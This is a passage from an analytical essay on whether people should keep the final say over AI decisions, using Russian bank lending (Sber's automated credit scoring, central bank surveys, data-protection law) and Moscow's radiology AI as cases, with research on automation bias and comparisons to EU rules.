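The most alarming figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. But the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a much higher error rate than a real system would have. No patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can badly mislead even experts, but it is weak evidence of how often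 this happens in hospitals.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a small British study, ten breast-screening readers caught 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI that failed to flag them.

Experience reduces over-reliance but doesn't remove it, and training doesn't fully prevent it either. In another trial in the same review, 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but wrong suggestions still made their reasoning worse. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm.

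Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between doctors who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's (82%) and doctors who saw the AI's first (85%). Committing first is a popular idea, but the AI's opinion seems to have been influenced by what the doctor had already written. This made it less independent, which may be one reason the approach didn't score higher.

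Advice that people can easily check looks more promising. A radiologist can look again at a spot the AI has marked, but checking a complete diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested that explanation directly. The contradictions that Lu's loan evaluators noticed were also easy to check.

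Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the chest X-ray study, has proposed dividing scans between AI and doctors. AI would read the scans it is confident about, and doctors would read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. This could well be more accurate than having a doctor check everything. But doctors would not have the final say on the scans AI read, and most Sber respondents would presumably object to that.

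Over time, people may also get worse at catching errors. In four Polish centres, experienced doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only three months before with three months after, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, a human final say will help less the longer people have relied on AI.

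### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Someone might want a human final say even if it makes decisions somewhat less accurate, partly because a person is easier to hold responsible. A doctor who signs off on a treatment can lose her licence, and the patient knows whom to complain about. When software decides, the developer, the hospital and the staff can each blame the others. The law isn't settled even for AI that only advises. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and may also be liable if she rejects a correct one.

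People also want to be able to appeal. A refused borrower can show a payslip to an employee who has the authority to change the decision. Some cases are also so unusual that the AI's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will handle them. A model might treat a year of parental leave as a collapse in income, while a loan officer would immediately understand it.

Finally, some decisions depend on values that people disagree about. Better data can show a bank how many reliable borrowers it refuses for each default it avoids, but not how many refusals are acceptable. The same is true of decisions about parole or who gets the last intensive care bed.

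However, a person who approves everything the AI decides provides none of this. In the formula, *w* and *c* are both zero, so the accuracy is the AI's. She takes the blame for decisions she didn't really make, which may suit the company that bought the software. An applicant who appeals to her gets the same answer. She doesn't notice the parental leave, and whoever set the software's cut-off has already settled the question of values. An officer with four hundred applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, while the Chinese lender's officers spend half an hour on the interview alone.

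I think this reply succeeds against a final say that exists only on paper.

It has less force against one that comes with enough time and a real chance to learn about the case. It also raises the question of which decisions need a person beforehand. An appeal needs a person only when a customer complains. People can debate and set the cut-off before the software handles any applications, and a law can make the bank liable for its software's mistakes. But somebody has to notice unusual cases, ideally before the bank sends the refusal.

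Even a careful person with the final say cannot detect some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time had no good way of discovering this, because it requires comparing the program's output with the results for thousands of patients.

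It's also hard to tell from outside whether a final say is real. If an officer rarely overrules the AI, she may be approving everything, or the AI may rarely be wrong. Her employer could find out by mixing old applications with known mistakes into her queue and counting how many she catches.

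## Who decides in Russian banks and clinics today

At Russia's largest banks, software decides on nearly all ordinary loans to individuals, and no employee sees the application. In Russian clinics, AI marks up scans and suggests diagnoses, but a doctor signs the conclusion. This is roughly what most of Sber's respondents wanted for medicine. Only 2% of them accepted the way lending works, including at Sber itself, though they may not think of credit scoring as AI.

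### How software decides on a loan

Suppose a customer opens a bank's app and asks to borrow 400,000 roubles for a year. The figures are invented, but the steps are typical.

The software first collects data on the customer's income, spending and credit history. The bank already has a record of income and spending if the customer's salary is paid there. Credit bureaus supply records of earlier loans, late payments and applications. Some findings end the process immediately. Since March 2025, for instance, Russians have been able to put a ban on new loans in their own credit history, mostly to protect against fraud, and a bank that finds such a ban has to refuse the loan.

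Next comes the credit score. A model estimates the probability *p* that the customer will default. A simple model adds up points for facts about the applicant and converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

In a simple model, every applicant might start at −3.2, with 0.45 added for a new job and 0.9 for a missed payment in the past year. An applicant with a new job and no missed payments would have a total of −2.75, which gives a 6% chance of default. One missed payment would raise the total to −1.85 and the chance to nearly 14%. Real models use far more variables, often in more complicated formulas, but they also produce an estimated chance of default.

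The software then compares that number with a cut-off. If the bank earns 6 roubles on every 100 it lends to someone who repays, and loses 54 on every 100 it lends to someone who defaults, a loan is worth making only if

(1 − *p*) × 6 > *p* × 54

which means that *p* has to be below 10%. The applicant with a 6% risk passes. With the missed payment, the same applicant would get a refusal.

For those who pass, the software sets the amount and the interest rate. Our applicant takes home 90,000 roubles a month and pays 15,000 on other loans. If the bank limits total loan payments to half of income, 30,000 a month is left for the new loan. At 2% interest a month, that repays about 317,000 roubles over a year, so the app offers this amount instead of 400,000. If the software set the rate at 3% a month because it rated the applicant as riskier, the same payments would repay only about 299,000.

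People made some of the important choices, such as what data to use and how much risk to accept, before this customer applied. Large banks interviewed for the Bank of Russia's consultation paper *Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025) said that people take part mainly in developing the models, validating them and deciding when to launch them. If a credit bureau has wrongly recorded a missed payment, the refusal goes out in seconds, without anyone asking the applicant about the payment.

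### What Sber's executives have said

In an earlier speech, reported in Interfax's *Sberbank wants to boost share of lending based on AI decisions*, Sber's Herman Gref said about 60% of loans were issued without human intervention. He wanted to raise that share to 85% and eventually to 100%. The automation then covered what he called "plain vanilla" products, but not things like project finance. By February 2026 he reported almost complete automation for individuals and an average of 75% for companies, with two products excepted. "We are moving toward eliminating people from all processes," he told a congress on public administration, according to Interfax.

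In June Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy, said at the St Petersburg economic forum that AI already approves the overwhelming majority of loans (Независимая газета, *Сбер: Искусственный интеллект уже сегодня одобряет подавляющее большинство кредитов*, 2026).

On 2 September Vedyakhin said that where mistakes have serious consequences, AI remains a support tool for now and a person makes the decision. This sounds much like the distinction in the survey. His examples, according to В городе N, were healthcare and complex manufacturing. He didn't mention lending, although the November survey named finance alongside medicine as an important matter. As a banker, he may have left it out because a wrong loan decision is usually easier to put right than a wrong treatment, though a family can still lose a flat if its mortgage doesn't come through.

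On 23 September Gref said that AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves, had become reliable at carrying out tasks. A year earlier, he said, their accuracy had reached 55% at best. He called how far to trust them with complex tasks "a big question" and thought each company should answer it for itself by weighing the risks. The headline in ПРАЙМ, that he called it premature to trust AI with complex tasks, is a bit stronger than what he said.

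Six days later, at a startup summit in Moscow, he said Sber planned to have AI issue 100% of loans to individuals and 75% of loans to companies "without human participation" by the beginning of 2027, according to АГН «Москва»'s *Сбер планирует выдавать кредиты физлицам только через ИИ с 2027 года*. Life.ru adds that Sber could already approve corporate loans in seven minutes.

The two September speeches were probably about different technology. On 23 September Gref said that large models had already overtaken the best experts in finance, but that it would take more work before Sber could use them as reliably as the ordinary systems it had built up over decades. Credit scoring presumably belongs to those ordinary systems. A bank can check a scoring model against years of repayment records, but it has much less evidence for judging how an agent will handle an open-ended task it has never done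 before. It is therefore consistent to let scoring models decide on loans while being wary of agents.

On 12 November, at Sber's investor day, Gref said that AI makes 99% of the decisions in retail banking. The goal for companies had been 75% by the end of the year, and the bank was heading for about 80%. He expected the whole organisation to be fully autonomous by the end of 2029, though he called this "managed autonomy", as ПРАЙМ reports. The same day, according to Аргументы и факты, Vedyakhin put AI-assisted lending to medium-sized and large businesses at about 8 trillion roubles. The fieldwork for Sber's survey began the next day, 13 November.

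The figures are hard to compare. The retail share was 99.9% in February and 99% in November, a difference that is probably due to rounding. The corporate share averaged 75% in February, yet 75% was also the target for December, so Gref may have been measuring different things. The percentages also seem to count decisions rather than money. If so, an overdraft for a bakery counts as much as a loan for a steel mill, and AI could make 80% of corporate decisions while people decided on most of the money. Vedyakhin's 8 trillion doesn't show how much of the money AI decided on, because a manager could still have approved a loan made "with the help of" AI.

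### How good the bank's reasons are

Gref denied that Sber wants high percentages for their own sake. On 12 November he argued that AI decisions are faster, more rational and more accurate, and lead to smaller losses. On losses, he had said in February that the cost of risk was 60% lower than with manual processes. A decision on a company took five to seven minutes on average.

Fast decisions benefit customers as well as the bank. A shopkeeper who has to pay a supplier on Friday gets little use from a loan approved the following week. Smaller losses could also mean cheaper loans for everyone who repays, if competition forces the bank to pass on the savings.

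The 60% is more doubtful, because Sber doesn't appear to have compared similar loans. Banks automate simple loans first and leave the complicated ones to people, so losses could differ even if software and people were equally good at assessing loans. A fair test would randomly assign similar applications to software or people. The car loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues did this, and the algorithm's default rate was 6.8% lower. This supports Gref on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

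He also said that AI is independent when making decisions, presumably meaning that, unlike some loan officers, it has no friends among the applicants and can't be bribed or rushed. This is a good point, but the model depends on the data people give it. If a bank used to turn down most applicants from a certain district, it has few records of people from there repaying, and the model's estimates for them will be poor. The central bank's AI ethics code recommends an outright ban on using race, nationality, language, religion or party membership in such decisions, but an address can still stand in for some of these.

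On the same day, Gref said that the role of qualified employees would grow, because nobody can yet trust AI to rethink the basis of a business model. According to ПРАЙМ, he would leave innovation and the study of customers' needs to people. In September he told the startup summit that he didn't expect AI to replace the heads of companies in the next ten years. Under this plan, people would keep making decisions about the bank, while software would take over decisions about customers, which are the ones Sber's respondents were asked about.

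### Other banks

Sber is ahead of most Russian financial firms, but other banks use AI too. In the central bank's 2025 survey of the industry, 24% of banks used AI regularly and another 19% were running pilots. More than 90% of all organisations surveyed had no process in which AI worked with a high degree of autonomy or without people.

The exceptions were among the 12 banks that the central bank classes as systemically important. Interfax's *Artificial intelligence becoming widespread at biggest Russian banks* (2025) lists them, including Sber, VTB, Alfa-Bank and T-Bank. Eleven of the 12 used machine learning in credit scoring. Their representatives told the central bank that AI's autonomy in scoring individuals and small and medium-sized firms was close to 100%. People still had to take part in decisions on complex loan products and large applications.

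Few Russian banks automate lending, but these 12 are so much bigger than the rest that most borrowers probably get their loans this way.

Bank customers don't seem to have asked for AI to make these decisions. The central bank's paper cites an October 2025 poll by the research firm NAFI, in which 43% of bank customers felt positive about AI in banking. Only 18% were ready to trust AI with money transfers, 16% would use it to open a deposit and 12% to arrange a loan. Many of the remaining 88% may already have taken a loan that a bank's software approved. Russia's national AI strategy sets a target of at least 80% of citizens trusting AI by 2030.

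Some of Sber's respondents wanted published independent checks, but the Bank of Russia's findings suggest that the industry isn't ready to publish much. Of the financial organisations that use AI regularly, 41% kept no record of AI incidents. More than three quarters of those using or testing AI believed that the number of incidents was close to zero, while a few counted thousands. Differences in quality can't explain the whole gap, and the Bank of Russia concluded that firms disagree about what an incident is. One bank might log every chatbot answer that annoyed a customer, while another logs only the errors that cost it money. Two thirds of the firms using or testing AI had no special rules for managing its risks, though their ordinary rules for operational risk may cover some of them.

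### Whether credit scoring counts as AI deciding

People who told Sber that AI shouldn't decide may not have been objecting to any of this. The published results don't include a definition of AI. In November 2026 most people probably take the term to mean a chatbot, and Sber's branches don't use chatbots to approve loans. Banks were scoring borrowers by formula long before anyone called it artificial intelligence.

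The industry draws the same distinction. The central bank asked banks that use or test AI which kinds they use for credit scoring:

| Kind of AI | Share using or testing it for credit scoring |
|---|---|
| "Traditional" AI, meaning classical machine learning | 62% |
| Deep learning | 22% |
| AI agents | 2% |
| Generative AI | 0% |

A respondent who was thinking of a language model that invents a reason to refuse a mortgage could therefore be content with how Sber lends today, while one who was thinking of any program that decides without a person would have to object. The survey doesn't show how many respondents had either idea in mind. It also doesn't show what they consider an important matter, and a credit card with a limit of 20,000 roubles may not be one.

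A better survey question would avoid the word "AI" and describe a case in which a bank's program turns down an application and no employee looks at it. It would ask whether this is acceptable for a credit card, whether it is acceptable for a mortgage, and whether it becomes acceptable if the customer can ask an employee to look again. Sber could put those questions to its applicants, including the ones it refused.

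### What a refused borrower can do

Article 16 of Russia's personal data law (152-FZ) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of someone's personal data if they have legal consequences for that person or otherwise affect their rights and legitimate interests. Such decisions are allowed only if the person consents in writing, or if another federal law permits them and lays down safeguards. The organisation must explain how it makes the decision and its possible consequences, and must give the person a chance to object. If the person objects, the organisation has 30 days to consider the objection and tell them the result.

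This protection is weaker in lending than it looks. Banks can rely on consent, which customers can give electronically, and someone who needs a loan has little reason to refuse. Article 16 stops a bank from deciding automatically without consent, but it doesn't oblige the bank to lend or to offer another way to apply. If Sber really does issue every loan to individuals without human participation, a customer who doesn't consent may have to go to another bank.

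The article also doesn't require a human to consider the objection. A bank might argue that it doesn't apply to refusals, since nobody has a right to a loan. The article protects personal data, so it doesn't help a company that is refused in seven minutes.

Under Russia's consumer credit law, a lender can also normally refuse a loan without telling the borrower why. But it has to report the refusal and a reason to a credit bureau, and anyone can get their credit report from each bureau free twice a year. Getting the report is probably the most useful step for the applicant with the wrongly recorded missed payment. The report shows the error, the applicant can dispute it, and after the correction the same model gives a different result on a new application. The report is less useful to someone whose record is accurate but misleading, such as a person who missed a payment while in hospital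 and needs somebody to listen to their explanation.

The central bank's ethics code for AI in finance, which it sent to the industry in July 2025, covers that case better. It recommends that financial firms

- tell customers when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious (item 4.2)
- let customers deal with an employee (2.3)
- have an employee review a decision made with AI if the customer asks (2.4)
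- explain what a customer needs to do for the AI's decision on whether they can get the service (2.5)

A firm can withhold the explanation if it has reasonable grounds to think that giving it would make the AI less effective. This exception is understandable, because applicants who knew exactly what counts in their favour could arrange their accounts to match. But a bank that doesn't want to explain anything can also use it as an easy excuse.

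The bigger weakness is that firms can ignore the whole code. The Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) describes it as advisory, and the central bank confirmed in May 2026 that it would stick to soft regulation, according to its *AI in finance* (2026). It may still make some recommendations binding if monitoring shows that firms don't follow them.

Firms seem to follow the one about talking to an employee. Of those using or testing AI, 88% let customers switch from a chatbot or voice assistant to a person. Some offer the switch, but others wait for customers to ask, and customers may not know that they can. This comes close to what Sber's respondents most wanted, which was a live specialist within reach, but it helps little if the employee can only repeat a refusal.

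Having an employee review the decision would be more useful, but the large banks interviewed for the central bank's own paper said they fully automate both issuing loans and reviewing decisions for individuals and smaller firms. They may make an exception for customers who insist. If they don't, a borrower who asks for a review only has the application run through the software again, contrary to item 2.4's recommendation.

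The paper does describe one service that would help people before they are refused credit. It shows customers their credit rating and the two factors that lower it most, with advice on each. The advice may be to ask a credit bureau to correct a mistake, or it may explain how late payments affect the rating. A bank could attach the same two factors to every refusal at little cost.

The European Union's rules differ from Russia's mainly in what happens after the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Its exceptions are wider than the Russian ones, because a company can also automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person. But where a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention,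 give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Russia's Article 16, people are entitled to an answer to their objection, but it doesn't have to come from a human. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on it, so a bank can't avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the score implies. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Under its Article 14, developers will have to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override their output and stop them, but a person won't have to approve each loan.

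Russia has no general AI law yet, only the bill that the government has redrafted in the industry's favour. The most important question for borrowers is whether the final law will give them an enforceable right to refuse AI and to ask for an employee's review, which the central bank now only recommends. If the law set out only general principles, borrowers would still have to rely on Article 16.

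### Who signs in a clinic

The default is the opposite in Russian medicine, where software can contribute to a diagnosis or an X-ray report but can't sign it. Under the law on health care, the attending doctor establishes the diagnosis, and under the health ministry's rules on X-ray examinations, a radiologist signs the report.

Moscow has gone furthest in using AI in clinics. Since 2020 the city's health department and its Centre for Diagnostics and Telemedicine have run a large experiment with programs that analyse medical images, including chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. When a patient has a scan at a city clinic, the city's radiology system sends the image to a program, which returns a copy with suspicious areas marked and a draft description. The radiologist can view both next to the original image and correct or ignore the draft before signing the report.

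This is advisory AI, though a radiologist with a long queue and a well-written draft has every temptation to sign it.

Mammograms are a partial exception. Russia's rules for preventive check-ups require two readings of each mammogram, traditionally by two doctors. Since 2023 Moscow has paid for AI readings out of compulsory health insurance, with the program doing one reading and a radiologist the other. The radiologist still decides, but the program has replaced a second doctor who could have disagreed. If the radiologist relies on the program's result, the two readings are no longer independent. The Swedish trial MASAI is reassuring about this kind of arrangement in general, though it tested a different program and kept two radiologists for the scans the AI rated riskiest.

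In Moscow's clinics, doctors enter a patient's complaints into a system called TOP-3, which proposes the three most likely diagnoses. The doctor can choose one of them or enter something else. This is level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Sber, whose lending system leaves no decision to the loan officer, helped develop TOP-3.

The difference makes sense for reasons besides the law. A bank learns within a year or two whether a borrower repaid, and it can use millions of such outcomes to correct its model. A clinic may never find out that a diagnosis was wrong, because the patient recovered anyway or went elsewhere. The bank also bears much of the loss from bad loans (though not from refusing people who would have repaid), whereas a missed tumour mostly harms the patient.

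### Registration, and scans that no doctor reads

Before a clinic can use a program to diagnose patients, the developer must register it as a medical device with Roszdravnadzor, the federal health regulator. The developer submits technical documents and the results of technical and clinical tests, and experts assess whether the program is safe and works as claimed. For image analysis, the clinical tests typically involve running the program on scans for which doctors have already established the correct interpretation.

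Roszdravnadzor, a state body, checks medical AI in Russia and can withdraw its approval after a program is registered. In November 2023 it suspended the use of Botkin.AI, a registered program for analysing medical images, because of a possible danger to patients. Credit models have no comparable state check. Banks validate their own models within the central bank's general rules on model risk.

Registration is also the closest Russian equivalent of the survey's "reliability check", but it permits a program only to advise. The approval covers the purpose the developer has documented, so if that purpose is to support a doctor's decision, a hospital can't let the program decide without a doctor, even when its results look good.

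That could change first for preventive scans, most of which show nothing wrong. Specialists at the Moscow centre have studied autonomous sorting, in which software clears the normal scans and radiologists read the rest. This could greatly reduce the number of scans radiologists have to read, because Russia X-rays the chests of millions of healthy people a year to look for tuberculosis and other diseases.

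Whether it's safe to let software clear scans without a doctor depends partly on the share of scans it clears and the share of those it clears wrongly. Suppose a city takes a million preventive X-rays a year, the software clears half of them, and one in 2,000 of the cleared scans shows a disease. Then 250 sick people a year would get a clean result that no doctor has seen. But radiologists who look at hundreds of normal chests a day also miss things. If they would have missed 400 sick people in the whole million, the new arrangement would be safer as long as they missed fewer than 150 in the half-million scans left to them, which they would have more time to read. To find out which arrangement is safer, researchers have to compare the two on similar groups of patients and then follow up everyone, including those with a clean result.

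Even a very good result wouldn't make this routine. Somebody would have to register a program for use without a doctor, and the health ministry would have to change the rule that a radiologist signs every report. The ministry would also have to decide who is accountable to the patient when no radiologist has signed the report.
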